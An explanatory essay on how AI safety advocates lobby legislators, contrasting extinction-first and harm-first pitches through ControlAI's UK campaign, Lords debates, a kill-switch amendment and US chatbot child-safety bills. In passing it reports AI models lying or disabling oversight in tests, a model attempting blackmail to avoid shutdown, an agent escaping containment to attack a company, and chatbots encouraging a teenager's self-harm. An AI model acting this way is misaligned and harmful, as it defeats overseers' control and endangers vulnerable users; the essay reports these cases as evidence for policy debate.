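# Extinction Warnings or Concrete Harms: How AI Safety Advocates Pitch Legislators

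## The two pitches and what a lawmaker is asked to do

Since 2023, many AI safety advocates, the people and organisations who try to reduce the dangers of artificial intelligence, have taken their case to lawmakers. Some say early and plainly that advanced AI could kill everyone. Others begin with harm that AI products have already done, such as injuries to children who confided in chatbots, and mention catastrophe later or not at all. The two groups disagree partly about tactics and partly about honesty. Most of the evidence on this disagreement comes from campaigns in the United Kingdom and the United States.

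Advocates can use either pitch to ask a lawmaker for the same thing. In an invented example, an adviser from a charity has half an hour to persuade a Member of Parliament to vote for a regulator that can test powerful AI systems before companies release them. The adviser could start with the warning about human extinction that the heads of the leading AI companies signed, then explain that nobody knows how to control a machine much more capable than its makers. Or the adviser could start with a thirteen-year-old girl in the MP's constituency who talked to a chatbot every night for a winter, and whose parents learned only afterwards that it had encouraged her to stop eating. Only the framing changes, meaning the aspect of the issue that the adviser presents first.

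In the extinction-first pitch, the advocate says early and plainly that advanced AI could kill everyone or permanently disempower humanity. In the harm-first pitch, the advocate leads with current or near-term harms and mentions catastrophe later, briefly or not at all. *AI Safety Briefing*, an April 2026 handout for citizens meeting American legislators, uses an extinction-first opening. It begins by defining superintelligence as AI that "significantly outperforms all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks", then immediately cites an estimate by the head of the AI company Anthropic that the chance of civilisational catastrophe is 10 to 25%.

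Much lobbying falls between the two pitches. John Sherman, who runs a non-profit that warns the public about extinction, argued in Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* that campaigners "have to take side roads to get to the destination", by which he meant talking about children, jobs and data centres. *AI Poses Doomsday Risks* (Brauner and Chan, 2023) argued for talking about extinction and present harms together. Other advocates replace "extinction" with "catastrophic risk", which covers very large harms, such as mass deaths, that some people would survive. Lawmakers also mix the subjects on their own. At a congressional roundtable in April 2026, which Rep. Min's office described in *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (2026), members moved from federal workers pasting sensitive data into chatbots, to AI-made pornography, to fears of destruction.

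### Why some researchers fear extinction

The fear starts with how developers make these systems. García Martínez (2025) is a policy adviser at ControlAI, a non-profit that briefs lawmakers on extinction risk. In *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, she says she tells MPs that "AI is grown, not built." Programmers write ordinary software line by line, but a neural network learns its abilities from data as training adjusts its internal numbers. Nobody can reliably tell from those numbers what goal the system will pursue in a new situation, so a developer can train for one goal and get another.

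That matters less while the system is weak. But a superintelligence, with abilities beyond human ones across most or all cognitive tasks, will probably achieve more of whatever it is pursuing if people can't switch it off and if it controls more computers, money and energy. Since it can out-plan the people who object, it may well get its way. That would be a loss of control, in which AI systems act against their operators' intentions and people cannot reliably stop or correct them. Humanity could then die as a side effect. The system doesn't have to be malicious or conscious for this to happen, a point García Martínez finds she has to make to lawmakers who assume that a scheming machine must be evil. And if AI systems take over the work of improving AI, they could go from manageable to unmanageable too fast for anyone to fix a mistake.

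People who accept this reasoning still disagree about the odds. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, writes in *Isn't it smarter to avoid talking about extinction?* that if the companies reach superintelligence, "everyone dies". The phrase is also in the title of a book he co-wrote. The Anthropic estimate in the handout is far lower and covers a broader category of disaster.

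Others reject the reasoning or its urgency. The computer scientist Andrew Ng subtitled *Existential Risk?* (2023) "I Don't Get It!" and asked for a conversation about realistic risks. In *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?*, Lazar, Howard and Narayanan (2023) believed that most of the experts who had signed a public warning about extinction thought runaway AI was some way off and would require a scientific advance nobody could foresee. If so, they argued, more urgent risks should come first. They also thought a "rogue human" using AI was more likely than runaway AI to cause the same harms, and would do so much sooner. AI has advanced a great deal since they wrote, when GPT-4 was eleven weeks old. That weakens the part of their case that depends on runaway AI being far off, but not the part about human misuse.

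### How the dispute began

On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco non-profit, published a one-sentence statement saying that mitigating "the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists as signatories Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited computer scientists alive, and the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Nobody from Meta's leadership had signed. The list also included Ted Lieu, a California Democrat and the sitting member of Congress whose presence Undark noted.

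The organisers wrote in a preamble, reproduced in DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023), that people found it hard to voice concern about the most severe risks and that a short statement might open the discussion. This narrow purpose helps explain why the statement contains no policy. The statement also gave later lobbyists a list of signatories to bring to meetings. As García Martínez points out, an adviser who asserts that AI could cause extinction has to prove it on the spot. Handing over the list lets the adviser ask instead what is worrying those people.

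The objection to all this is two months older than the statement. In late March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, another non-profit, published an open letter calling for a pause of at least six months in training systems more powerful than GPT-4. The letter cited "Stochastic Parrots", a 2021 paper on the dangers of language models, which angered four of the paper's authors. In *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*, Gebru, Bender and colleagues (2023) called the letter fearmongering that steered attention to imaginary "powerful digital minds". They wrote that it ignored the exploitation of workers and theft of data behind AI products, the flood of synthetic media, and the concentration of power in a few hands. Margaret Mitchell, one of the four, told Reuters that ignoring active harms was "a privilege that some of us don't have" (*AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign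 citing their research*).

On the day the extinction statement came out, Lazar and colleagues replied that other AI risks were as important and "much more urgent". In June, the journal Nature ran an editorial titled *Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today*. Its closing lines include the sentence "Fearmongering narratives about existential risks are not constructive." *Nature and the Machines* (Price and Connelly, 2023) quotes those lines and disputes them.

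The word "distraction" covers several different complaints here. In *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, an essay with two co-authors, Lajoie and Sridhar argue that people and institutions have limited attention, so a hypothetical danger crowds out real ones. Hoes and Gilardi later tested that claim in survey experiments. Gebru and her co-authors think that talk of machine minds shifts responsibility from the builders to the machines. Nature's editors worried about who gets to speak, since company executives were setting the terms of the debate, and about an arms race among nations that want the all-powerful machine for themselves. Lazar and his co-authors suspected the rules that AI executives proposed, which they expected to entrench those executives' power. An experiment could show that extinction talk takes no attention from present harms, but it would not answer the other complaints.

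The Center for AI Safety never asked anyone to choose between immediate harms and extinction. In the press release, its director, Dan Hendrycks, named malicious use and misinformation as immediate risks for governments to address alongside extinction.

By 2025 some people who fear extinction from AI also supported the harm-first pitch. Trippenbach and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, accept that AI carries a risk of human extinction but recommend talking about jobs, relationships and mental health, because they expect those subjects to win public support. A tech founder makes a similar case in *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* (2026), but says that extinction may work on parliamentarians in private, while the public needs something concrete before it will act. Gebru and Mitchell were candid in leading with present harms because they think those harms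 matter most, but these newer supporters face the charge that they may not be candid if they talk to an MP about deepfakes when they are more worried about superintelligence.

### The risk, the policy and the place

Arguments over the two pitches often treat three separate choices as one. An advocate chooses which risk to name, where to name it, and what to ask the lawmaker to do. The advocate can use the word "extinction" in a private briefing, a public campaign, or the text of a bill. The request might be to sign a statement, sponsor a bill, or vote for a ban.

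ControlAI warns lawmakers in Britain and the United States of the same risk but makes different requests. Its British campaign statement cites the risk of extinction and requests "binding regulation on the most powerful AI systems", according to García Martínez in *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*. In the United States, ControlAI tells Congress that the world should prohibit superintelligence. If British lawmakers responded better than American ones, it would be unclear whether they were more open to the warning or had faced an easier request.

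Ted Lieu is an even clearer example because the comparison involves only one person. He signed the extinction statement in 2023. A year later, as co-chair of the House AI Task Force, he told Politico, in *In DC, a new wave of AI lobbyists gains the upper hand*, that being scared of advanced models was not enough to legislate on: "I would need to know what is the threat or the harm". He need not have changed his mind, since signing a statement only commits a politician to a concern, while writing a law means specifying what a company may not do in terms a court can apply.

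The setting matters for similar reasons. Soares recalls dinners at which elected officials were more frightened of superintelligence than the advocates around them, who had been talking about terrorism. But officials don't have to defend dinner remarks to voters. García Martínez treats a public stance as the signal worth having because, as her earlier post explains, parliamentarians are polite and won't tell a visitor that a meeting was a waste of time. Wording can also change in draft legislation. *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach?* describes a House of Commons amendment whose drafters framed it around catastrophic risk and national security. Its 11 sponsors included John McDonnell (Labour) and Sir Desmond Swayne (Conservative), who had both backed the campaign statement with "extinction" in its first line.

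The two pitches are difficult to compare because they tend to come with different policy requests. Advocates who open with extinction often want a ban or a treaty, while those who open with harms to children often want age checks, warnings or a right to sue, which are smaller requests with fewer opponents. When a chatbot bill passes and a superintelligence ban stalls, it is hard to tell how much the pitch mattered, because the policy, the opponents and usually the legislature also differ.

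### What a pitch can cost

A pitch can be measured by whether it wins a signature or a law, but it can also do harm, and the harm advocates argue about most is lost credibility. A lawmaker may find the extinction claim outlandish, or may accept it, wait a few years, see no disaster and stop listening. Politico reported that Jay Obernolte, the Republican who chaired the House task force, was already hearing more colleagues question whether advanced models were so dangerous. Soares thinks the larger danger is that advocates push issues they privately consider secondary. Their arguments then sound slightly "off", he writes, and listeners conclude that the speaker is confused or hiding something. Transformer reports that the commentator Anton Leicht considers expert credibility among the AI safety community's best assets and fears that a clumsy popular campaign on everyone's grievances could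 damage it.

Party division is harder to undo. One party's support for a cause can make the other party less likely to support it, which is what polarisation means here. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* cites American climate politics as a warning and proposes addressing parents, farmers and software developers each in terms they recognise. García Martínez would call that risky, because she argues that an advocate who changes the message to please one party loses the trust of anyone who hears both versions. Both could be right if advocates change their examples but keep the claim and the request the same, though that takes discipline.

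Some laws also fail to address the risk the advocate cares about. A statute that makes chatbots check users' ages leaves a company free to build a superintelligence, and Soares has watched colleagues promote narrower worries for years without, as far as he can tell, getting anything that would prevent one. The founder replies that laws can expand after they pass. After the death of Molly Russell, a British teenager, her father campaigned against the harmful material that Instagram's algorithm had shown her. Parliament went on to pass the Online Safety Act, which covers far more than that material, and the government has since extended it to AI chatbots. The example shows that laws can expand, but each extension the founder describes protects people who use online services or appear in images on them. None restricts what a company may train in its own data centre, which is the step that matters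 to somebody worried about extinction.

### Who is across the table

What an advocate can sensibly ask for depends on the lawmaker's position. UK Parliament's *Backbench (backbenchers)* defines a backbencher as an MP or member of the House of Lords who is neither a government minister nor an opposition spokesperson. Backbenchers can sign statements, question ministers, propose amendments and vote, but the government controls most of the Commons timetable, and a bill without its support rarely becomes law. According to García Martínez, an MP's team has two to five people, many of whom spend their days on constituents' problems, and hardly anyone has time to read up on AI.

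A minister has civil servants to do the reading and can get a bill into the government's programme. But ministers must publicly support whatever the government has decided, and those who won't are expected to resign, as BritPolitics explains. A minister who privately shares the fear of extinction may therefore be unable to sign anything about it, and a long list of backbench signatures is weak evidence of what the government intends.

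Any member of Congress can introduce a bill, though party leaders and committee chairs decide which bills get a vote. Members also have more staff. The Committee on House Administration's *Members' Congressional Handbook* (2023), in its June 2026 update, allows each Representative 18 permanent employees and 4 more who are interns, part-time or otherwise temporary. Advocates in Washington often end up talking to one of these employees. In *Speaking to Congressional staffers about AI risk*, by Orpheus and hath, Orpheus counts some 50 to 70 meetings with staffers in two months of 2023, whereas García Martínez met the parliamentarian in person at 126 of her first 140 briefings.

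State legislators have far fewer staff than members of Congress. They average 4.4 each, and 1.7 where the legislature is part-time, according to State Innovation Exchange's *The State of State Legislatures*; the average member of Congress has eight times as many as the average state legislator. Many state legislators hold a second job, and NCSL's *Full- and Part-Time Legislatures* (2024) puts average pay in the part-time group at about $18,000 a year. Even so, State Innovation Exchange calculates that the average state legislature enacted 28.8% of the bills its members introduced in 2021, compared with 7.4% for the Congress of 2019 and 2020. A state legislature can give advocates a law that keeps companion chatbots away from children, but not a worldwide prohibition on superintelligence, which national governments would have to negotiate.

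## ControlAI's extinction briefings to UK parliamentarians

Much of the practical case for the extinction-first pitch comes from one campaign. Since late 2024, a few ControlAI advisers have briefed backbench MPs, members of the House of Lords, and members of the devolved legislatures in Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland. By 5 May 2026, 125 parliamentarians had signed the campaign's statement, which has "extinction" in its opening sentence, although the advisers were told that nobody would sign it when they first showed it to people in Parliament.

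### From a cold email to a signature

García Martínez, who leads this work, began by looking for parliamentarians with a known interest in AI. That was slow, so she started writing to people who had shown no interest, and more of them agreed to meet than she had expected. When people didn't answer, she kept writing. She reports that nobody got angry and some thanked her, because a busy office tends to answer whatever is near the top of the inbox. At the end of each meeting, she tries to ask which colleagues might also be interested.

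A briefing lasts about 45 minutes, and two advisers usually lead it. García Martínez estimates that 80 to 85% of the parliamentarians she met in the first months knew AI mainly from occasionally using a chatbot, such as to draft a speech. One staffer told her that ChatGPT was only good for chicken recipes. So she starts with the list of people who signed the 2023 extinction statement, explains how developers train AI, and compares the AI industry with industries that have to prove their products are safe, such as aircraft and medicines. She brings newspaper articles, which parliamentarians often ask to keep, and a YouGov poll done with ControlAI in which 87% of the British public wanted developers to prove that their systems are safe before release.

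Some listeners object that technology bosses exaggerate the danger to attract investors. García Martínez answers that Geoffrey Hinton left Google to speak about the risk, and that some employees were willing to give up shares worth millions to do the same. One parliamentarian assured her that a company's board would stop any project with unacceptable risks, since "that is what boards are for!" She suggests responding by asking whether boards always prevent harm.

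The advisers then ask the parliamentarian to sign. Those willing to have their name and photograph on ControlAI's *Campaign Statement* page need only send an email. The advisers hope that signatories will go on to speak publicly and act in Parliament. Des Browne, a former defence secretary who was among the supporters by December 2025, has at least spoken publicly. In a commentary for the defence think tank RUSI, Browne (2026) argued that all governments should in principle be able to agree on a prohibition on superintelligence.

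García Martínez now raises these later steps early in the meeting. She changed her approach after a parliamentarian interrupted her to ask what to do about the problem, complaining that they would otherwise go home "very aware" but with no idea how to act. An MP has an obvious task when a constituent can't get to work by bus, but not when warned about superintelligence, unless the adviser suggests one.

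### What the signatories agreed to

The statement's signatories first note that Nobel laureates, AI scientists and the heads of leading AI companies have said that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. They then praise specialised AI, such as systems that advance science and medicine, for helping growth and public services, but warn that superintelligent AI would compromise national and global security. Finally, they say Britain can have the benefits and reduce the risks if it keeps its promise to introduce binding regulation on the most powerful AI systems.

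The statement is easier to sign than its first line suggests. The sentence about extinction accurately reports what other people have said, so an MP who thinks extinction very unlikely could sign it in good conscience. The second part lets a signatory support AI in hospitals and talk about national security, which politicians of every party want to be seen taking seriously. The statement doesn't mention a ban, and what it requests was already government policy. Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat peer and signatory, later reminded the Lords that ministers had promised binding regulation in July 2024. A Labour backbencher who signs is therefore asking ministers to keep their promise, while a Conservative can use it to point out that they haven't.

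The early advice against using the word "extinction" was wrong. García Martínez recalls that the staffers and MPs who first saw the draft gave the same advice, and that she at times came to believe they were right. She kept the word because leading experts had used it and she did not want to soften their message. In her first 70 or so briefings, a third of the lawmakers signed.

She takes from this a rule that when someone criticises the pitch, she should ask how many people have said the same thing. She will change a minor point on limited evidence if there is a lot to lose, but she wants far more evidence before giving way on a core belief. She compares policy to a building, where an advocate should protect the load-bearing walls and not lose the permit over a windowsill. The rule worked here, but it would also have kept her using a bad message for some time, because a campaigner has too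 few reactions at the start to tell a good message from a bad one.

Her other reason for keeping the word is moral. She thinks an advocate who believes humanity could die doesn't help lawmakers by hiding that belief. She also had less need to adapt her briefings to each party than she had expected. She found that whether a lawmaker was Labour or Conservative was a weaker guide to how a meeting would go than whether they had studied computer science, worked on problems that need coordination, such as the environment, or had a child in the technology industry. Seniority also sometimes mattered more than party.

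The signatures don't establish that mentioning extinction helped, because no comparable group of parliamentarians received a statement that made the same request but opened with children harmed by chatbots. That opening might have drawn more signatures or fewer. To find out, ControlAI would have had to divide its list at random and have the same advisers make the same request for binding regulation to both halves, changing only the opening. Researchers have run similar tests on the public, but answering a survey is a smaller commitment than letting a campaign put one's photo on its website.

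### Evidence from today's machines

ControlAI's extinction briefings also say a lot about how current AI models behave. When García Martínez talks about loss of control, she recommends a 2024 paper by Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deception. Its researchers gave models a goal, let them discover that their developers planned to interfere with it, and found that some lied or tried to disable the oversight. The Times covered the paper under the headline "'Scheming' ChatGPT tried to stop itself from being shut down", and she often mentions the article to show that the subject is already in the news. Parliamentarians were very surprised to hear that no engineer had programmed this behaviour.

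Lawmakers used the same sort of example when they spoke for themselves. In January 2026 Lord Goldsmith, a Conservative, told the Lords about an Anthropic system that, in an experiment, had tried to blackmail the engineer in charge of it when told it would be shut down. An incident outside the laboratory followed that summer. *Should AI be formally recognized as a national and global security threat?* (Ahmed, 2026) reports that OpenAI revealed in July that an agent it was testing had escaped from a secure area and attacked Hugging Face, an AI start-up. Baroness Berger, the Labour peer who publicly leads ControlAI's British campaign, complained that she had to scroll far down the news to find it.

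A harm-first advocate also uses present-day evidence, but for a different purpose. The blackmail attempt took place in a test and hurt nobody. It matters only as a sign of what a more capable system might do, so the listener still has to accept that such behaviour could lead to catastrophe. A parent describing harm to their child doesn't need the listener to accept any prediction. The Hugging Face attack falls between these two kinds of evidence, since it did real damage and also showed an AI system outside its operators' control.

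### The numbers

lgonza and a co-author count 125 signatories, taking their ControlAI figures from the organisation's impact report, website and staff. Of these signatories, 32 sit in the devolved legislatures and 93 at Westminster, split almost equally between the Commons and the Lords, so about 46 are MPs, or 7% of the House of Commons. About three full-time advisers, in an organisation of 9 to 15 people, did the parliamentary work and held more than 160 meetings.

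About 48.5% of the politicians who hadn't supported the campaign before a meeting went on to sign. That rate excludes anyone who signed by email or before the meeting started, and there seem to be many of them. Even if all 160 meetings had been with different lawmakers who were not yet supporters, that rate would give about 78 signatures, so roughly 45 more must have come from people whom no briefing persuaded. lgonza and the co-author credit 5 to 10 signatures to emails that ControlAI's British subscribers sent to their representatives. The rest of this group may have read the statement and agreed with it, or seen a colleague's name on it. The extinction wording didn't put these people off even without an adviser there to explain it, which is a point in ControlAI's favour, but their signatures make the list a poor measure of what the briefings achieved.

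The success rate also covers only the parliamentarians who agreed to meet. Andrea Miotti (2026), ControlAI's founder, writes that the British campaign started with cold outreach to all lawmakers. ControlAI says it has briefed more than 150 parliamentarians, roughly a tenth of the members of the four legislatures. Those who agreed to a 45-minute briefing on superintelligence, perhaps after several emails, were probably more curious or more worried than colleagues who ignored the emails, so the rate can't be applied to those colleagues.

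The share of briefed parliamentarians who signed rose from one in three in May 2025 to nearly one in two a year later. The later figure covers the whole campaign, so either those briefed more recently signed at an even higher rate or some of those briefed early signed later. The increase could have come from the advisers' added practice, the longer list of signatories they could show, or AI becoming more capable and more prominent in the news.

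The campaign's starting date is uncertain. García Martínez dates the first briefings and requests to sign to September 2024, ControlAI says it has briefed lawmakers systematically since November, and Miotti and the comparison both count from December. Most likely, the early meetings were with parliamentarians García Martínez had picked for their interest in AI, and the mass emailing came later, though this doesn't fully fit the comparison's claim that the campaign had no parliamentary contacts in December. ControlAI gained about eight signatories a month counting from December, or about six counting from September.

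The total passed 100 in the second week of December 2025, according to California Insider's *More than 100 UK lawmakers back call for regulations on advanced AI*. Andrea Miotti put it at more than 110 by January 2026. On 30 July Ahmed said it was "more than 125", so the campaign grew slowly after May, unless Ahmed was repeating the May figure.

### A comparison with eight other campaigns

lgonza and the co-author set ControlAI beside eight British campaigns that they chose for variety. They collected figures on how many people each had recruited, how long that took, how many staff it had and what advantages it began with. They disclose that they belong to Torchbearer Community, a group that some ControlAI staff founded and that works with ControlAI, and that ControlAI could comment on their draft. They conclude that its recruitment speed is "at or near the top" of the set and that giving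 it more money would be among the most cost-effective ways to reduce the risk of extinction.

| Campaign | Supporters counted | Time | What support meant |
|---|---|---|---|
| ControlAI | 125 parliamentarians | 16 months | Signing a statement that requests binding AI regulation |
| Zero Hour | 192 MPs and 54 peers | about 5.5 years | Backing a climate and nature bill |
| People's Pledge | 87 MPs | about 12 months | Backing a referendum on the EU |
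| Friends of the Earth's Big Ask | 412 MPs | 3.5 years | Signing a Commons motion with no legal force |
| Conservative Environment Network | over 130 MPs at its peak | 15 years | Joining a caucus with broad principles |
| Net Zero Scrutiny Group | about 50 | about 3 years | Signing open letters |
| Results UK | over 375 parliamentarians | 40 years | Joining all-party groups |
| PSC Councillor Pledge | 1,152 local councillors | about 2 months | Filling in an online form |
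| Greenpeace's Project Climate Vote | 223,737 voters | about 12 months | Pledging a vote |

The last two rows don't count parliamentarians, and the others count very different acts. Zero Hour's supporters backed a particular bill, which opponents can attack clause by clause, while ControlAI's supporters asked the government to write one. The comparison rates both requests as "high" in difficulty, which seems too high for ControlAI's.

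The ranking also depends on which politicians are counted. Among MPs, who have to answer to voters and party whips, ControlAI gained about three supporters a month, about the same as Zero Hour averaged over a much longer period. The People's Pledge gained seven a month, and the Big Ask, which ended in the Climate Change Act 2008, gained nearly ten. Including peers puts ControlAI ahead of Zero Hour, and including members of the devolved legislatures widens its lead.

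ControlAI started with fewer advantages than the People's Pledge or Friends of the Earth. When the People's Pledge launched, polls already showed 61% of the public in favour of a referendum, much of the press was sympathetic, and Boris Johnson signed within ten days. Friends of the Earth had over a hundred staff and got some 200,000 people to write to their MPs. Few parliamentarians had thought about superintelligence in 2024, so it is impressive that three ControlAI advisers persuaded dozens of them to sign a statement about it. But since none of the eight campaigns was about AI, the comparison can't show whether advocates should open with extinction or with harms to children.

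### The view from the ministries

ControlAI's signatories are mostly backbenchers and peers, while AI companies focus on the people who decide which bills the government introduces. Using government disclosures from late 2024 to the end of 2025, lgonza and a co-author counted at least 530 meetings between ministers and the AI industry or its allies, and about one with ControlAI. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, which leads on AI, held 314 of the 530. In its meetings about AI, industry outnumbered everyone else by nearly nine to one.

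The contrast is a little unfair, as the two authors partly acknowledge. The 530 meetings involved more than 50 organisations, so the average was perhaps ten each, and meeting companies is part of a minister's job. Some of those companies want to build data centres in Britain and would have reason to meet ministers even if nobody were proposing to regulate them. ControlAI has also reached the centre of government by other routes, briefing the Prime Minister's office and presenting a full draft bill there.

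Still, the government hasn't done what the signatories asked. DLA Piper's *UK: the King's Speech 2026* (2026) notes that the May 2026 King's Speech, in which the monarch reads out the government's plans for new laws, did not mention a dedicated AI bill. By then, 125 people had signed the campaign's request for one.

### Two debates in the House of Lords

On 8 January 2026 Lord Fairfax, a Conservative, opened a short Lords debate by thanking ControlAI for helping with his speech. He asked ministers to recognise publicly that superintelligence threatens humanity with extinction, to prevent its development in the UK, and to champion an international agreement against it. These requests go well beyond the campaign statement. ControlAI says its work led to the debate, but some of the credit belongs to Fairfax, who told the House he had first spoken on the subject in his twenties. He could also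 cite the head of MI5, the domestic security service, who had recently warned of AI systems that "may evade human oversight and control".

Of the twelve peers who spoke before the minister replied, three used the word "extinction", according to the transcript at Parallel Parliament (2026), a site that republishes the official record. They were Fairfax, Goldsmith and Baroness Ritchie, who thanked ControlAI's advisers for their briefings. Three other speakers didn't use the word, although ControlAI lists them as supporters and they had signed a statement about extinction. Baroness Kidron talked about Britain's dependence on American technology, Viscount Camrose asked for an agreed definition of artificial general intelligence, and Clement-Jones asked for binding legislation and better training.

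Parliamentarians also raised harm to children. Baroness Foster, a former First Minister of Northern Ireland, spoke about AI teddy bears and about young people who had taken their own lives after becoming attached to chatbots. She then explained that AI systems are grown rather than built, a line García Martínez uses. Baroness Cass shared her concern for children but said she was "even more worried" about superintelligence.

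The minister, Lord Leong, said the Technology Secretary was considering what more to do about chatbots and had urged Ofcom, the media regulator, to use its powers, which include fines of up to 10% of a company's revenue. On superintelligence, he offered research, including up to £15 million for work on keeping advanced AI under control, and doubted that a single AI bill could cover everything. The contrast is only slightly encouraging for advocates who lead with concrete harms, because Ofcom already had legal powers over some chatbots that the minister could point to.

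Three weeks later Lord Hunt, a Labour peer who also thanked ControlAI, asked the government to seek an international moratorium on superintelligence. According to Parallel Parliament, ten peers spoke before the minister and split about evenly. Hunt, Foster, Clement-Jones, Lord Strasburger and the Bishop of Hereford wanted a moratorium or something close to it. Lord Tarassenko thought a moratorium would be unenforceable, and Lord Patel thought it would not work. Baroness Neville-Jones called it highly desirable but saw no chance of it while Donald Trump was president. Lord Markham feared the West would stop while North Korea carried on, and Lord Stevenson hoped ministers had no plan to suppress the technology.

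Most of the doubters accepted the danger but still rejected the policy. Neville-Jones spoke of "a catastrophe for humanity", and Markham took seriously the experts who put the risk at around 10%. For an advocate, this is probably the most useful result of the two debates. Markham would have had the same worry about North Korea if Hunt had opened with something gentler than catastrophe.

Baroness Lloyd, replying for the government, said that existing regulators should handle most AI at the point of use, and she declined to speculate about new laws. When Berger asked in February when superintelligence might arrive, the government replied, according to Parallel Parliament, that some experts believed AI could exceed human abilities by 2030, with significant effects on national security. Ministers were therefore willing to repeat much of the warning in Parliament, but they did not change their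 policy.

The debates also attracted some ridicule. After peers asked another question about superintelligence on 26 January, *Can superintelligent AI be regulated?* (2026), a column in The Spectator Australia, compared them to Caligula, the Roman emperor who declared war on the sea. The column mocked the idea that a British government could stop AI. Asking for something unrealistic can damage credibility as easily as making a frightening prediction.

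### The kill switch amendment

On 18 March 2026 Alex Sobel, a Labour MP who supports the campaign, tabled an amendment to a government bill on cyber security. ControlAI helped draft the amendment, new clause 12 (NC12), which would have allowed the government to take powers to shut down data centres, or the AI systems running in them, in an emergency. Operators would have had to install the necessary equipment and rehearse its use. A minister who ordered a shutdown would have had to explain it to Parliament within seven days, and the companies could have gone to the High Court.

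Sobel's text, which Westminster Brief's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026) reproduces, doesn't contain the word "extinction". It defines "catastrophic risk" as a reasonable likelihood of large-scale disruption to essential services, serious damage to national security, or severe, large-scale harm to human life. Superintelligence appears only near the end, in a clause that would have required ministers to consider it in a report every six months. The clause describes AI systems that can compromise national security, escape human oversight and upend international stability, and gives "superintelligent AI" as one example, so ControlAI's *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment* overstates when it calls this a definition of superintelligence that could be the first in law.

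The power was also narrower than Sobel suggested. Parallel Parliament's *Preparedness for National Emergencies Debate* (2026) records him telling the Commons on 2 June that it would apply where there was enough evidence that things "will go wrong", and that it would cover the development of superintelligence in British data centres. Under the text, a minister would need reasonable grounds to believe that an AI system had already helped to compromise an important computer network. A company could therefore train a superintelligence in Britain without triggering the power until such a compromise occurred, and training one abroad would not trigger it at all.

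The Commons debated the bill on 16 June. Sobel spoke, but his amendment, NC12, never came to a vote. Valerie Vaz MP's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026) lists the three amendments MPs voted on, all of which they rejected, and NC12 isn't among them. The bill passed to the Lords without it. ITPro's *An AI kill switch 'only solves half the problem' with national security* reported in September that Clement-Jones had proposed a similar power there, which he called a "vital safety net". The government rejected that too, arguing that blocking a dangerous model in Britain would do little if the model remained available elsewhere, according to a BBC report relayed in Slashdot's *UK Government Rejects 'Kill Switch' Idea For Dangerous AI* (2026).

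On 19 October, the government tabled an amendment of its own. According to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*, ministers wanted to be able to find out how cyber security incidents involving AI happen and prevent repeats, and detailed rules would follow after consultation. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, interprets the amendment as giving ministers very broad discretion to inspect AI companies and test their systems anywhere in the world.

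If Smith is right, the same bill on which Sobel and Clement-Jones failed may give Britain some of the binding regulation requested in the campaign statement. ControlAI's supporters had kept the subject in front of ministers for seven months. But the Hugging Face attack had also happened in that time, and a new prime minister had appointed an AI minister to attend cabinet. Either could have led the government to act without a campaign. The clause ministers chose concerns cyber security. Sobel, meanwhile, had introduced a far more ambitious bill, written by ControlAI, that would prohibit superintelligence, as Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on 'superintelligent' AI* reports.

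### Canada and the United States

ControlAI has since taken the method to Canada, where it makes a harder request. Its Canadian statement, quoted in AI Governance Tracker's *ControlAI Canada Campaign Statement on Superintelligent AI*, calls for an international "trust but verify" regime to prohibit superintelligent AI. Liberal and Conservative MPs have signed it, along with several senators and a Bloc Québécois MP who signed on behalf of the party's members. This weakens the suspicion that the British signatures depended on a mild request, since the Canadian statement combined the warning with a prohibition and still drew support from rival parties. However, prohibition by treaty is a long way off, and supporting it carries little risk for a Canadian MP today.

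One staff member met 100 Canadian lawmakers in about nine months, according to lgonza and the co-author. Andrea Miotti says this work led to a series of parliamentary hearings on AI risk and superintelligence, where he testified alongside Connor Leahy, Max Tegmark and others who share his concern. The hearings gave lawmakers a public record to quote, but the witnesses mostly agreed with one another, so their testimony doesn't show how well the case for prohibition holds up against opposing arguments.

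In the United States, ControlAI advisers working the equivalent of 1.2 full-time jobs briefed 18 members of Congress, about 3% of the total, and met staff at more than 90 congressional offices in about nine months. Where they met only staff, they had to persuade an aide, who then decided whether to pass the warning on to the member.

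## Child safety and chatbot bills in the United States

While ControlAI was warning congressional offices about extinction, parents whose children had died or hurt themselves after confiding in chatbots were also asking Congress to act. In September 2025, California's legislature passed a law on companion chatbots, AI systems that act as a user's friend or partner. The following spring, a Senate committee approved a stricter federal bill with no votes against it. These two bills are the main American case for the harm-first pitch, but an imperfect one, because most of the people on record making the pitch were parents, doctors and child-safety groups who were asking only for safer chatbots.

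### What legislators heard

Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, killed himself in February 2024 after months of talking to a chatbot on Character.AI, a service where people converse with invented characters. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company. California legislators read about the case in *Companion chatbots* (2025), a staff analysis from the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection for a July hearing. The chatbot had once told Setzer not to talk about suicide, but on his last night it urged him to come home to it. The analysis also describes a Texas lawsuit over a 17-year-old with autism who lost about 20 pounds and withdrew from his family. When his parents tried to limit his use of the chatbot, it allegedly wrote that it was sometimes not surprised to read of children killing their parents.

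Garcia told a Senate subcommittee in September 2025 that her son "spent his last months being manipulated and sexually groomed by chatbots", according to K-12 Dive. Matthew Raine, whose son Adam had confided in ChatGPT before his death, and another parent, Mandy Furniss, also testified.

These cases were much easier for a lawmaker to assess than a briefing on superintelligence. The lawmaker could read what the chatbot had written and knew which company ran it. How far the chatbot had caused a death was a question for the courts, but lawmakers did not have to answer it to agree that a chatbot should refer a suicidal child to a crisis line.

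### California's SB 243

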